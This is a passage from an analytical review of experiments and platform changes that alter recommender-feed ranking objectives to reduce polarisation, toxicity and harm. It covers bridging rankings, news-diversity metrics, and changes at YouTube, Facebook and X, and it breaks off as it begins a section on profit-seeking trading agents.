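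The method also reorders only posts that X's engagement ranking has already selected, so it can't recover a report that X left out. The larger obstacle may be getting people to use it. At Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, most platforms said that only a few percent of people used any ranking control other than following accounts. Everyone else would get the platform's default weights.

### Diversity in news

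News organisations have long chosen stories by editorial judgement as well as popularity. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures intended to express that judgement in numbers. It argued that variety alone is not enough and that the right kind of diversity depends on a news service's role in a democracy.

- Calibration is how closely a reader's recommendations match their own interests.
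- Fragmentation is how much different readers' recommendations diverge.
- Representation is whether the recommendations cover parties or viewpoints in the same proportions as the whole pool of articles.
- Activation compares the emotional tone of the recommendations with that of the pool.
- Alternative voices concerns perspectives that the reader would otherwise miss.

RADio, a later framework, expresses each measure as a divergence between two distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) notes that the framework makes the measures consistent with one another and can account for rank, so that an article at the top counts for more than one at the bottom. To use RADio, a publisher needs labels for each article's topic, tone and political actors, and errors in the labels carry over into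 the measures.

Suppose half the articles in the pool are about one party and half are about another, but 90% of a reader's recommendations are about the first. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the pool and the recommendations, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0.15. A publisher could rank articles by predicted interest while keeping the divergence below some limit.

*Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) stresses that a high divergence is neither good nor bad in itself. A public broadcaster that wants the whole country to share the same main news might aim for low fragmentation, while a service for specialists could accept much more. *D-RDW* (2025) therefore has the publisher choose target values first and judges recommenders by how close they come. Publishers could answer a charge of paternalism by pointing out that an editor who picks a front page makes the same choices, and that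 written targets at least let other people see and dispute them.

For the governor report, the important measure is activation. If half the articles in the pool are angry, a list that is 90% angry has a divergence of 0.15, and so does a list that is 10% angry. A publisher that set only a target of 0.15 could therefore promote the report or bury it, so it also has to specify the direction. Representation doesn't solve this problem if it measures only how often each party appears, because a flattering profile of the governor then adds as much coverage of her party as the report about the contract.

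## Field experiments that changed people's feeds

Jia and colleagues measured people's hostility right after they read a prepared feed. To learn how an objective affects people over weeks or months, researchers have to put it into the feeds people open every day. Three teams did this around the 2024 US presidential election. Stray and colleagues tried five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit. Piccardi and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down on X. A team led by William Brady of Northwestern University built its own feeds for Bluesky.

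### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues chose two of their rankings themselves and took the other three from a competition with expert judges. Their browser extension fetched up to 50 posts at a time, sent the text to a server and displayed whatever the server returned. It did the same for the control group, but the server returned the posts unchanged, so that everyone had the same delay.

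- *Uprank Bridging* orders posts and comments by six qualities that Google's Perspective software looks for in text: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* also subtracts points for qualities such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage.
- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that cut against party stereotypes, such as one in which a prominent conservative supports a Democrat.
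- *Diverse Approval* replaces posts about political or social issues with ones that a language model expects both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- *Add News* inserts stories from 95 news outlets on topics the person already sees, up to 15% of the feed.

The first two rankings only reorder what the platform has already selected. The second one scores each item as

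score = B − ½P − ½T

where B is the average of the six good qualities, P covers manipulative or divisive rhetoric, and T is the average of toxicity, identity attacks, insults and threats. Take the angry but accurate report about the governor's road contract. If the software gives it 0.9 for reasoning, 0.9 for moral outrage and 0 for everything else, B is 0.15 and the outrage costs 0.05, so the report scores 0.10. An insult rated 0.8 would cost another 0.10 and bring the score to zero. This ranking therefore tolerates anger better than name-calling. It has no term for accuracy, so a well-argued falsehood would do just as well as the report.

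In tests, the Perspective classifiers ranked a comment that had a given quality above one that lacked it between 86% and 97% of the time. The team dropped a classifier for "nuance" because it mostly picked out long comments. Nobody systematically checked the language model that predicted what both parties would like, so a weak result for *Diverse Approval* could mean that the idea is wrong or that the model's predictions were inaccurate.

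### A small fall in polarisation

Participants answered surveys at sign-up, in the week before the November election, and in the week before the January inauguration. An index of affective polarisation combined how warmly they felt towards each party's voters with how comfortable they were having friends from each party. Across all five rankings, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the control group (95% confidence interval −0.051 to −0.003).

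The gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 points on the 100-point feeling thermometer. Stray and colleagues compare this with the long-run rise in American polarisation of about 0.6 points a year, so the change equals two and a half years of that rise. It is also less than 4% of the participants' average gap of 40 points. The interval for the 1.5-point change runs from −3.0 to +0.1, so it isn't significant at the 5% level by itself, which the abstract doesn't mention.

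About half of the change in the index came from people feeling less warm towards their own party. That half should count for less if the main concern is hatred of opponents.

| Ranking | Polarisation (95% interval) | Reported experience | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | **−0.042** (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | **−0.37** | **+0.48** | **−0.22** |
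| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) | **−0.064** | **−0.46** | **+0.36** | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | **−0.51** | +0.01 |
| Add News | **−0.044** (−0.077 to −0.011) | **−0.068** | **−0.38** | +0.19 | −0.04 |

The first two columns of results are in standard deviations and the last three in minutes a day. Bold marks effects that are significant at the 5% level.

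Only two rankings reduced polarisation significantly, and the intervals overlap too much to tell which of the five is best. A simple correction for testing five rankings would require a p-value below 0.01. *Add News* is right at that limit, and *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* just misses it. The combined result is better evidence than either because the researchers registered that analysis in advance and all five estimates are in the same direction.

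They found no significant effect on well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. *Add News* did not raise news knowledge even though it was designed to. Short surveys inside the feeds detected no effects either, but few people answered them. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

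People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The questions covered whether they had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen something they thought bad for the world. *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* account for most of the decline. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post about the results, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team suggests that news about the other party may be unpleasant, and admits that it never really tested the rankings on users beforehand. The loss is at least as large in standard deviations as the gain on polarisation, so it would be odd to dismiss it as negligible while calling the gain important.

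The group sizes in the paper add up to 9,709, while its abstract reports 9,386 participants. The difference is harmless, because the larger number includes everyone with usable data from the extension and the smaller one leaves out those who never completed the first survey. The fall in survey responses matters more. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registration had allowed for as many as 12,000 people at the final survey, but fewer than a third of that number answered it, so the experiment had less statistical power than the team had hoped for.

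### Whether engagement really held up

The paper's full title claims less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement". In the headline results, daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (about 7% of average use) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11%), and rose by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11%). Facebook would be unlikely to accept that a 7% drop leaves engagement intact.

The researchers preregistered total time across the three platforms as the main measure and time on each platform as a secondary one. Total time fell by about 2%, and the data are consistent with a loss of nearly 5%. Total likes, comments and similar actions rose by 0.13 a day from a base of about six, which could also be due to chance. The team had planned to report engagement per post seen, but a software fault spoiled the Facebook data it needed.

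The way the headline figures combine the rankings is also a problem, because the results are almost identical to those for the two Perspective rankings alone. This is probably because the statistical model compares people who enrolled on the same date and are equally far into the experiment on a given day. For most control users, time in the experiment is counted from September, when the Perspective rankings began. The other three rankings began in October, which would leave almost no control users to compare them with.

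An average of the five separate estimates, weighted by group size, gives −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.11 on Reddit. This makes the losses smaller but also removes more than half of the gain on X. For *Challenging Stereotypes*, the changes on the three platforms add up to −0.25 minutes, but Stray and colleagues report a total of +0.06 and do not explain the difference.

Losses also seem to have differed by party. Democrats' total time hardly changed, while everyone else's fell by about 0.7 minutes a day, although the difference between the groups is significant only at the 10% level. Democrats made up 62% of the sample, so a platform with a more conservative audience might lose more.

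These figures all cover desktop browsers only. The team recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, but many still used the sites very little there. Half of those with a record of X use before the experiment averaged less than about 13 seconds a day. Such low exposure could hide larger effects on polarisation or engagement.

### Moving hostile posts on X

Piccardi and colleagues made a narrower change and gave people far more exposure to it. Their participants spent an average of 44 minutes a day (median 19) on X in a desktop browser. A language model checked each political post for the eight anti-democratic attitudes that Jia and colleagues had used, and posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, hostile posts made up about 11% of what people saw.

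The team ran two experiments in parallel in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed them. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts so far down the feed that exposure fell by 91%. In the other, it added about 11 hostile posts a day, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment lasted ten days. The team recorded normal behaviour for the first three days and altered people's feeds for the remaining seven.

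Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on the 100-point thermometer (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.5 points cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Each result is only just significant, but together they are much more convincing, because if neither change had any effect, both experiments would come out significant in the expected directions about once in 1,600 attempts. Participants probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since 74% said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

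Seeing fewer hostile posts also made people less angry and less sad while scrolling, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in how often people recalled feeling those emotions over the week, so the effect on mood probably faded quickly.

Piccardi and colleagues detected no effect on visits, time spent, likes or reposts. They conclude that any effect on engagement is probably small, but their experiment was too small to establish this. In their 2024 preprint, the repost rate with fewer hostile posts was 0.46%, against 0.74% in the control group, and the like rate was 4.15% against 4.96%. With more hostile posts, both rates were higher than in the control group. None of these differences is statistically significant, but a drop of more than a third in reposts would not be small if it were real.

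*Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022) reports an earlier field experiment that gives some support to the pattern. George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, who also worked on Stray and colleagues' study, and three co-authors used a browser extension to hide toxic posts. Stray and colleagues cite it as causal evidence that toxic content draws more engagement. If that holds generally, a platform that hides such posts should expect to lose some engagement.

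A commentator for Science Media Centre Spain called for tests on more platforms, in more countries and over longer periods after Piccardi and colleagues' study. Brady's experiment on Bluesky lasted eight weeks, but it also took place in the United States.

### Correcting what people think others approve of

Brady's team focused more on what people believe is normal than on how they feel about the other party. A few people do most of the toxic posting and sharing. According to a summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, only 13.6% of participants engaged with toxic content, and the top 5% produced three quarters of that engagement. A feed that amplifies such people could make toxic argument look more widely accepted than it is.

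The team's alternative, called "diversified extremity", gives less weight to people who post constantly and makes toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes all three parts. But in Kellogg Insight's *Can we take the doom out of scrolling*, Brady says that the team made no "top-down decision about content itself", which is hard to reconcile with filtering for toxicity. Because the experiment tested the three parts together, it can't show whether giving less weight to the most active accounts would have worked alone.

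The researchers targeted moral and emotional posts about conflict between groups, and the diversified feed contained 6–7% less of this content than the engagement feed. The diversified feed also made people better at judging how appropriate others thought it was to post toxic content. The engagement feed had made them worse at this by about 5 points on the survey's scale.

Second-hand accounts differ on the direction of that error. Northwestern quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts". According to the summary of the paper, users instead underestimated how much their peers would tolerate. Both accounts describe the result as unexpected, which fits the summary better, since the researchers expected that seeing more toxic posts would make them seem more acceptable. If the summary is right, the engagement feed distorted users' beliefs about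 others but did not make toxicity seem normal.

The diversified feed's failure to reduce perceived hostility is only weak evidence against it. The team planned its sample to detect effects of 0.20 standard deviations, about seven times the fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues measured, so the study could easily have missed a change that small.

Two findings are encouraging for platforms. After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more overall than people with the engagement feed, even though they rated the posts slightly less enjoyable. And according to Northwestern University, people with the engagement feed did not post, like or share significantly more than people with the other feeds, although small differences could have gone undetected.

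### How large the effects are and how long they last

| Experiment | What changed | Length of the change | Harm measured | Cost measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stray and colleagues | Five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit | Three to four months by the final survey | Affective polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations | Reported experience down 0.038 standard deviations; total time down about 2%, not significant |
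| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts moved down on X | One week | Warmth towards the other party up 2.1 points out of 100 | No significant change in time, visits, likes or reposts |
| Brady's Bluesky experiment | Less weight on extreme users and toxic posts | Eight weeks | Targeted content down 6–7% against an engagement feed; no significant change in perceived hostility | Overall enjoyment up after the election; individual posts rated slightly less enjoyable; no significant change in posting, liking or sharing |

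Stray and colleagues' 1.5-point result is the change in the gap between the parties, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' 2.1 points is the change in warmth towards opponents alone. The two are therefore not directly comparable, though Stray and colleagues describe them as similar. If about half of the 1.5 points came from warmth towards opponents, as the index suggests, the comparable figure is around 0.7 points, a third of what Piccardi and colleagues found. Heavier use of the altered feed in the X experiment could explain much of the difference.

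Both effects are small, but the earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 did not detect any effect on polarisation, and neither did Gauthier and colleagues on X. Those experiments changed the order of posts, the number of reshares or the share of like-minded sources. The newer experiments may have found an effect because they selected posts based on how the posts treat the other side.

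The Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopts one of its rankings. The extension couldn't reach phones, where most people use social media. People who become less polarised also tend to share less polarising material, and politicians and journalists might change their tone to suit a new ranking. The argument about phones is the strongest because it doesn't depend on assumptions about how anyone else will behave.

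There is less evidence about whether the effects last than "six months" suggests. The study ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but the last survey was in January. By then the two Perspective rankings had been running for just over four months and the other three for just over three, or less on Facebook. The polarisation estimate also combines the January answers with a larger number from before the election, when those three rankings had been running on Facebook for at most about two weeks. The study doesn't report separate results for the two surveys. An effect of 0.04 in early November that shrank to 0.01 by January would average about 0.028, weighted by the number of responses, so readers can't tell from the published figure whether the effect was steady or fading.

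In its post, the team nevertheless calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". It contrasts them with the effects of one-off treatments such as watching a video or talking to an opponent, which reduce polarisation by an average of 5.4 points before wearing off. Unlike a one-off treatment, a new ranking can be kept running for years. But nobody has measured whether the benefit lasts that long, or whether any of it remains once people go back to their old feeds.

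### Removing bad posts or adding good ones

The two Perspective rankings come closest to a direct test of this choice, because they differ only in whether they penalise bad qualities. Rewarding good qualities alone reduced polarisation by 0.015 standard deviations, and adding the penalties brought the reduction to 0.042. That suggests the penalties accounted for most of the reduction, but Stray and colleagues acknowledge that the difference could be chance.

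*Add News* did equally well without removing anything. In an earlier experiment, the economist Ro'ee Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets with opposing political views, which also reduced polarisation, by about 0.03 standard deviations. *Challenging Stereotypes* and *Diverse Approval* both replaced political posts with better ones, and neither had a significant effect. The results therefore depend heavily on which posts a feed adds, and the theory behind a ranking has been a poor guide to whether it works.

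Demoting hostile posts looks like the safer option for a platform choosing now. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment and the second Perspective ranking both support it, and neither showed a clear loss in how people used or experienced the service overall. *Add News* had one of the two largest effects on polarisation but also the largest drop in reported experience. Stray and colleagues suspect that inserted posts may have crowded out posts people valued, but *Add News* deleted nothing, so the news itself is a likelier cause of its drop.

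Demotion can go too far, however. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* tested a bridging feed on a simulated network. The feed reduced moral and emotional political content but led people to underestimate how common some of it was. Someone who never sees the other side's anger may think better of its voters but be badly surprised by an election result. Brady's aim of matching the feed to what people in the network actually think at least gives designers a point at which to stop demoting content.

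### Whether X could have had both

*Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* is the best evidence that X was not on its Pareto frontier. It reduced polarisation and raised time on X by 0.48 minutes a day, or 16%, with an interval from 0.31 to 0.65. The increase in time is large enough relative to its uncertainty that it is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after allowing for the study's many comparisons. *Diverse Approval*, which also aimed to bridge divides, cut time on X by 17%, so the result applies to one particular ranking and not to bridging in general.

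But the experiment changed the rankings on all three sites at once, so people may have moved from one to another. Participants who had not used X before the experiment showed no detectable fall in time on Facebook. This is consistent with the overall fall coming from people leaving Facebook for X, although X users may also have disliked the new Facebook feed more for some other reason. When Piccardi and colleagues changed the ranking on X alone, they found no significant change in time spent there.

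X was therefore probably not maximising the time desktop users spent on it, but it might not have kept the whole gain if it had adopted the ranking and its rivals had not. Its managers may also care more about advertising revenue or phone use, which neither experiment measured. A cleaner test would give one group the new ranking on X only and another group the new ranking on all three sites, then compare their time on X.

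## What platforms and publishers found when they changed their own objectives

Platforms can run longer and broader tests than a browser extension allows, but they decide which results outsiders see. So most of what the public knows about these changes comes from company announcements, leaked documents and court filings.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time and surveys

In 2012 YouTube changed its ranking objective from clicks alone to a combination of clicks and watch time. Clicks alone are a poor objective because a misleading thumbnail can attract as many as an honest one. Suppose 10% of people click on a video with a lurid thumbnail and give up after 30 seconds, while 6% click on a plainer one and stay for five minutes. The first video gets more clicks, but it averages only 3 seconds of viewing per person who sees the thumbnail, compared with 18 for the second.

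YouTube reported that clicks fell at first and retention rose over the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite this account but give no figures for either change.

Ranking by watch time still promotes videos that people sit through and then regret. YouTube later added predictions of how viewers would answer surveys to its ranking system. Its engineers described the method in 2019, but the review by Cunningham and colleagues includes no measured effect of the surveys. YouTube's best-documented result is still that watch time recovered after it demoted "trashy" videos.

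These results support the third premise, that the system still does its job under a new objective. They give much less support to the second, because retention and watch time don't measure harm. Rewarding watch time could even have encouraged compulsive viewing, since that also increases watch time.

### Facebook after 2018

In 2018 Facebook made "meaningful social interactions" the objective of its feed, giving more weight to exchanges between people, such as comments. The company surveyed 100,000 people and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new ranking and a group who had gone without it for six months. In another test, the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook rose by 0.5%. Results for other questions about satisfaction and relevance were barely significant or not significant.

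The well-being result is informative because the survey was large. If Facebook split the sample evenly, the survey had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.018 standard deviations, smaller than the fall in polarisation that Stray and colleagues reported. However, the comparison misses any effect that reached both groups through friends or publishers.

In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote that people engage more with posts that come close to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like them. In 2019 Facebook's analysts found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality on the company's own scoring system. In 2020 they looked at the posts with the greatest reach, especially the top 1–2%, and found that users were more likely than average to call them "bad for the world" and less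 likely to call them "good for the world".

Some publishers had learned to exploit this. A substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans had administrators outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia. Their main tactic was to copy posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

Anger seems to help posts spread. Researchers who analysed front-page Mexican news stories on Facebook in 2021 found that a large increase in "angry" reactions (two standard deviations) went with 21% more reshares, the strongest link of the four reactions they compared. This is only a correlation, since the accurate report about the governor's road contract might provoke both anger and reshares because it matters. Facebook's internal analyses compared posts with one another, not the feed before and after 2018, so they don't show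 how much of the problem the new weighting created.

Facebook later tried several remedies, which Cunningham and colleagues compiled mostly from leaked documents and press reports about them.

| Year | What Facebook changed | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Added predicted answers to "worth your time" when ranking political posts | Views of misinformation down 12% in a 15-day test |
| 2021 | Stopped raising political posts for predicted comments and shares | None given |
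| 2022 | Added a prediction that the viewer would dislike the post | "Viral inflammatory content" down 8–10%; "worth your time" answers up 3.3% |

The 2021 change is the clearest case of a platform removing an engagement signal that it blamed for harm. In the first section's example, a reply weight of 5 put post B ahead of post A. If both posts are political and replies no longer count, A ranks higher, with a score of 0.10 to B's 0.04. The governor report would lose the same points as a baseless insult, because the change applied to political posts of any quality. Two other platforms at the workshop said they also used modified ranking for civic and health posts.

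The dislike prediction is more selective but has less training data. Negative reactions on Facebook were about 0.5% as common as positive ones. Some people also report or block posts as a tactic to stop others from seeing them, so several platforms limit how much such signals count.

Both remedies that were measured changed what people saw by around a tenth, but effects on people's general outlook have been much harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move broad measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative comparison with other people fell by 2%, with no effect on general well-being. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works", having found that it could protect teenagers from unwanted contact by strangers but that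 making them happier in general was quite difficult.

An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. A 1% average change across all users might come from a 10% change for a tenth of them. Diet videos that are harmless to most viewers may be dangerous to someone with an eating disorder. YouTube researchers have therefore worked on reducing the "unhealthy" content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it. Success at this is hard to judge from the average change across all users.

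### What insiders agreed on, and what they could leave out

Cunningham and colleagues' review drew on a workshop of 18 people, including current staff of seven platforms and former staff of an eighth. They spent eight hours on 20 propositions that the organisers had drafted, and the organisers then searched for public evidence on each.

The best-supported finding is that ranking by engagement keeps people on a platform. When Facebook gave some users a roughly chronological feed, the time they spent fell by 3% in ten days and was still falling when the test ended. In the 2020 election experiments, time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter kept one group on a chronological feed from 2016, and by 2022 those users saw about 38% fewer posts a day than others. Jonathan Stray argues in *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Tech Policy Press)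 that people who keep returning to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. This is reasonable, though habit could also bring them back.

The chronological feeds were worse in some respects, perhaps because they lacked some of the usual ranking's filters for poor content. Posts from untrustworthy sources made up a 70% larger share of what people saw on Facebook and a 20% larger share on Instagram, and Twitter users saw about 8% more posts that were close to abusive.

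Cunningham's earlier essay, *Ranking by Engagement* (2023), explains why a company that wants people to return would add such filters. It argues that posts with the most immediate appeal are often the most disappointing, and that a platform forced to choose between engagement and retention would choose retention. The public evidence that such filters raise retention consists mainly of YouTube's demotion of trashy videos and Facebook's two-year test of ranking without some quality terms. Most platforms use quality signals, but this adds little evidence because they may do so to satisfy advertisers, regulators or app stores.

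The review's evidence on surveys is weaker. Most platforms at the workshop already used them in ranking, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, describes their use across platforms as "far from pervasive". Both could be true, because companies that send staff to a workshop on alternatives to engagement are probably the most interested in those alternatives. Several platforms also said that predicted survey answers correlated with long-term retention, but a correlation doesn't show that ranking by those answers would make more people stay.

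Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes using large-scale surveys to learn whether short videos match viewers' real interests. Meta reports significant improvements in recommendation quality and satisfaction. A company would want to improve both anyway, and a video that matches a viewer's interests can still cause harm, such as lost sleep.

Readers can't check most of what the workshop participants remembered, because the review doesn't identify the platforms behind their unpublished results. People tend to remember surprising tests better than dull ones, and staff may be free to discuss a success but not a failure. Selective reporting can distort the record even if every published figure is correct. If a company tests 100 changes that do nothing, two or three will appear to help by chance at the usual 5% threshold, and publishing only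 those would misleadingly suggest that the company knew how to improve its feed.

Leaks tend to have the opposite bias, since people usually leak documents to expose a problem. Lawyers who sue a platform also quote whatever helps their case. In 2023 Massachusetts cited a 2021 Meta document about the option to hide like counts. Only 0.72% of people hid them when they had to turn the option on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. These are Meta's own numbers, and the gap is too large for selective quotation to explain. It suggests that an optional setting may achieve much less than a changed default.

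Evidence is more trustworthy when it doesn't suit the person who released it. Leaked documents revealed a 12% fall in misinformation views on Facebook, even though that result reflects well on the company's engineers. Leaked documents also showed that Facebook's 2018 objective failed to improve well-being. This finding suits neither side especially well, because it undercuts both Facebook's hopes for the objective and the claim that it made people measurably unhappier.

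### X's change to its reply signal

On 13 July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the platform would show people's posts more often to their "mutuals", the accounts they follow that follow them back. X's ranking had been missing information about mutuals, he said, and reply sections had come to feel like a "battleground" with strangers, according to Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026).

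In August, after leaving that position, Bier described the change more ambitiously in response to Epstein and colleagues' finding that X promoted posts at odds with users' values. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of people seeing "ragebait", or posts meant to provoke anger. He said that X had given that prediction "a 15x boost if it's a friend's post" and that this had reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude.

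Giving more weight to replies between users who follow each other could plausibly help. Suppose a friend wrote post A and a stranger wrote post B. With X's August weights of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, B ranks higher, with a score of 0.17 to A's 0.10. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user named Mick reads X's public code as giving 20 points to a reply between users who follow each other. At that weight A scores 0.25 and overtakes B, though B is still three times as likely to draw a reply. B's score doesn't fall, so a stranger's provocative post loses its place only when a friend's post outscores it. Angry replies to friends also count for more.

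Going from 5 points to 20 is a fourfold increase, so Bier may have meant that X added 15 points, not that it multiplied the weight by 15. Mick also found code that would ignore predicted replies on posts designed to attract replies. That would address provocation more directly, but he couldn't confirm that X had turned it on.

An order of magnitude would mean a fall of about 90%. Piccardi and colleagues reduced hostile posts by about that much, but they did it by identifying the posts and pushing them far down the feed. Digital Trends' *X is teaching its AI algorithm something social networks once understood* (2026) noted in July that X had not disclosed how strong the boost was or how the company would measure success. A company that chooses its measure after seeing the results can pick whichever one improved most.

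*Twitter Thoughts For You* (2026) provides the nearest thing to an independent check, one user's count of items in their own feed. Accounts the user followed supplied 27% of the feed in April and 37% of the first 300 items after the July change, so strangers' share fell by about a seventh, from 73% to 63%. If strangers posted all the ragebait and were as provocative as before, ragebait would also have fallen by about a seventh, far less than 90%. Other users quoted in the post said their feeds had become almost entirely mutuals, so the effect may vary widely. A reporter at Engadget saw no such improvement in a feed full of "right-leaning troll accounts".

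None of these people measured how much ragebait X showed before and after the change. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* reports that X has promised a tool that will show users whether its ranking systems have affected their posts. Outsiders would still need a sample of feeds from both periods and a fixed definition of ragebait to check Bier's claim.

### News publishers and smaller platforms

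The Guardian publishes a "Deeply Read" list, which ranks articles by how long readers spend on them instead of how many people open them. According to Nieman Lab (2024), ranking by attention time alone put old or obscure articles at the top, because the few people who found them read them closely. The newspaper therefore includes only articles from the past 24 hours, uses eight hours of reader data and drops anything that attracted very little interest.

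The governor report would probably rank higher on such a list than in a feed that rewards repeat visits, if people read it to the end. But people may also spend a long time on an article because it is long or badly written. The list shows that an editor can build a usable alternative to page views. To test whether it benefits readers, a publisher could randomly show some of them the list and others a ranking by page views, then compare what they learned and whether they kept subscribing.

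In 2023 the video platform Dailymotion announced a feed meant to let people "debate and confront their opinions". It reranks recommendations to include videos that express a strong or different opinion on subjects the viewer already enjoys. The Knight-Georgetown Institute classes this as bridging, but a video that one side finds outrageous would also fit that description. Sparkable, a small non-profit platform, is closer to the usual meaning of bridging because it gives more visibility to posts rated highly by users who have previously disagreed with one another.

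### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a week-long campaign to persuade people to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly clips, most under 30 seconds, telling viewers that it was late. The platform boosted these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) compared 100,000 of those users with 100,000 others.

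| Effect of the boost | Campaign week | Following eight weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +14.75% | +3.6% to +6.9% |
| Total use | +2.18% | +0.8% to +1.0% for six weeks, then no detectable effect |
| Live-stream viewing | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

These figures cover everyone assigned to the boost, although only 18.5% received a reminder in their feeds, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Luo and colleagues estimate that late-night use rose by 93% and total use by 13.5% among people who received a reminder because of the boost. People who never opened the app late at night showed no change, as expected if the boost worked as designed.

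Luo and colleagues think the campaign unintentionally taught the recommender what to show. They describe the process in roughly these steps.

1. The recommender underestimates how much some users like celebrity videos, so it seldom shows them any.
2. Because those users see few celebrity videos, they give it little evidence that the estimate is wrong.
3. The campaign raises a reminder's score enough to put it in the feed. After one appears, the boost stops for that user.
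4. Some users watch the clip and keep scrolling, which provides the missing evidence.
5. The recommender updates its estimate and goes on showing more of what those users like after the campaign has ended.

Suppose a video needs a score of 8 to enter the feed, and the software gives a celebrity clip 5 when the user's real tastes would justify 12. Without a boost, the clip never appears and its score stays at 5. A temporary boost of 4 takes it to 9. If the user watches and the software raises its own estimate from 5 to 9, similar clips can enter the feed without a boost. Luo and colleagues call this "forced exploration".

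Luo and colleagues couldn't see inside the recommender, so they looked for signs of retraining in what it showed. Games took a 3.9% larger share of recommendations during the campaign and over the next eight weeks, while current affairs lost 1.8% during the campaign and 1.3% afterwards. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos in people's feeds tended to gain the most. Viewers also became more likely to watch what was recommended, but the increase wasn't concentrated in the same categories. The researchers take this as evidence that the clips hadn't simply advertised celebrity content.

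This is reasonable evidence that the feed changed, but it doesn't show why. The mix may have changed partly because people were awake later, if viewers prefer games and anime at night. Games normally made up 3.9% of recommendations, so a 3.9% relative increase adds less than one video to a daily feed of about 400, which seems unlikely to explain much of the extra viewing by itself. Luo and colleagues suggest that the recommender also got better at choosing videos within each category, but they didn't observe this directly.

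Another piece of their evidence is weaker than they imply. They expected the largest changes in users who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, because the software had the most left to learn about them. The estimates follow that pattern. The celebrity share rose by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle groups and didn't rise in the group that had seen the most, but the differences from that group aren't statistically significant.

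The increase in use is more certain than the explanation for it, because it comes directly from the random assignment. The true increase may be larger than measured if shared training data spread some of the change to the control group. Late-night use rose in the first week, so an ordinary test would have detected the failure, but a test that stopped with the campaign would have missed the two months that followed. Luo and colleagues didn't measure sleep or well-being, so they can't say how much harm the extra viewing did.

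The campaign added a message about sleep to a system whose objective still rewarded viewing, likes and shares. When people responded to the message by watching, the objective did not penalize it. A penalty for viewing after 1 a.m. would at least have made the same response count against showing more videos, and a fixed stopping time would have applied regardless of what the recommender learned. The platform tested neither, so the experiment is good evidence against relying on reminders but doesn't show how well a changed objective would have worked.

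## How profit-seeking trading agents learn to manipulate and collude

The first premise about markets is that rewarding trading agents for profit causes some of the manipulation and collusion that critics fear. This is easier to study than the effect of a recommender feed, because economists can work out which behaviour earns the most profit and who loses money from it. But nearly all the evidence comes from simulated markets, where agents can earn profits as high as a cartel's without colluding.

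### Why spoofing pays

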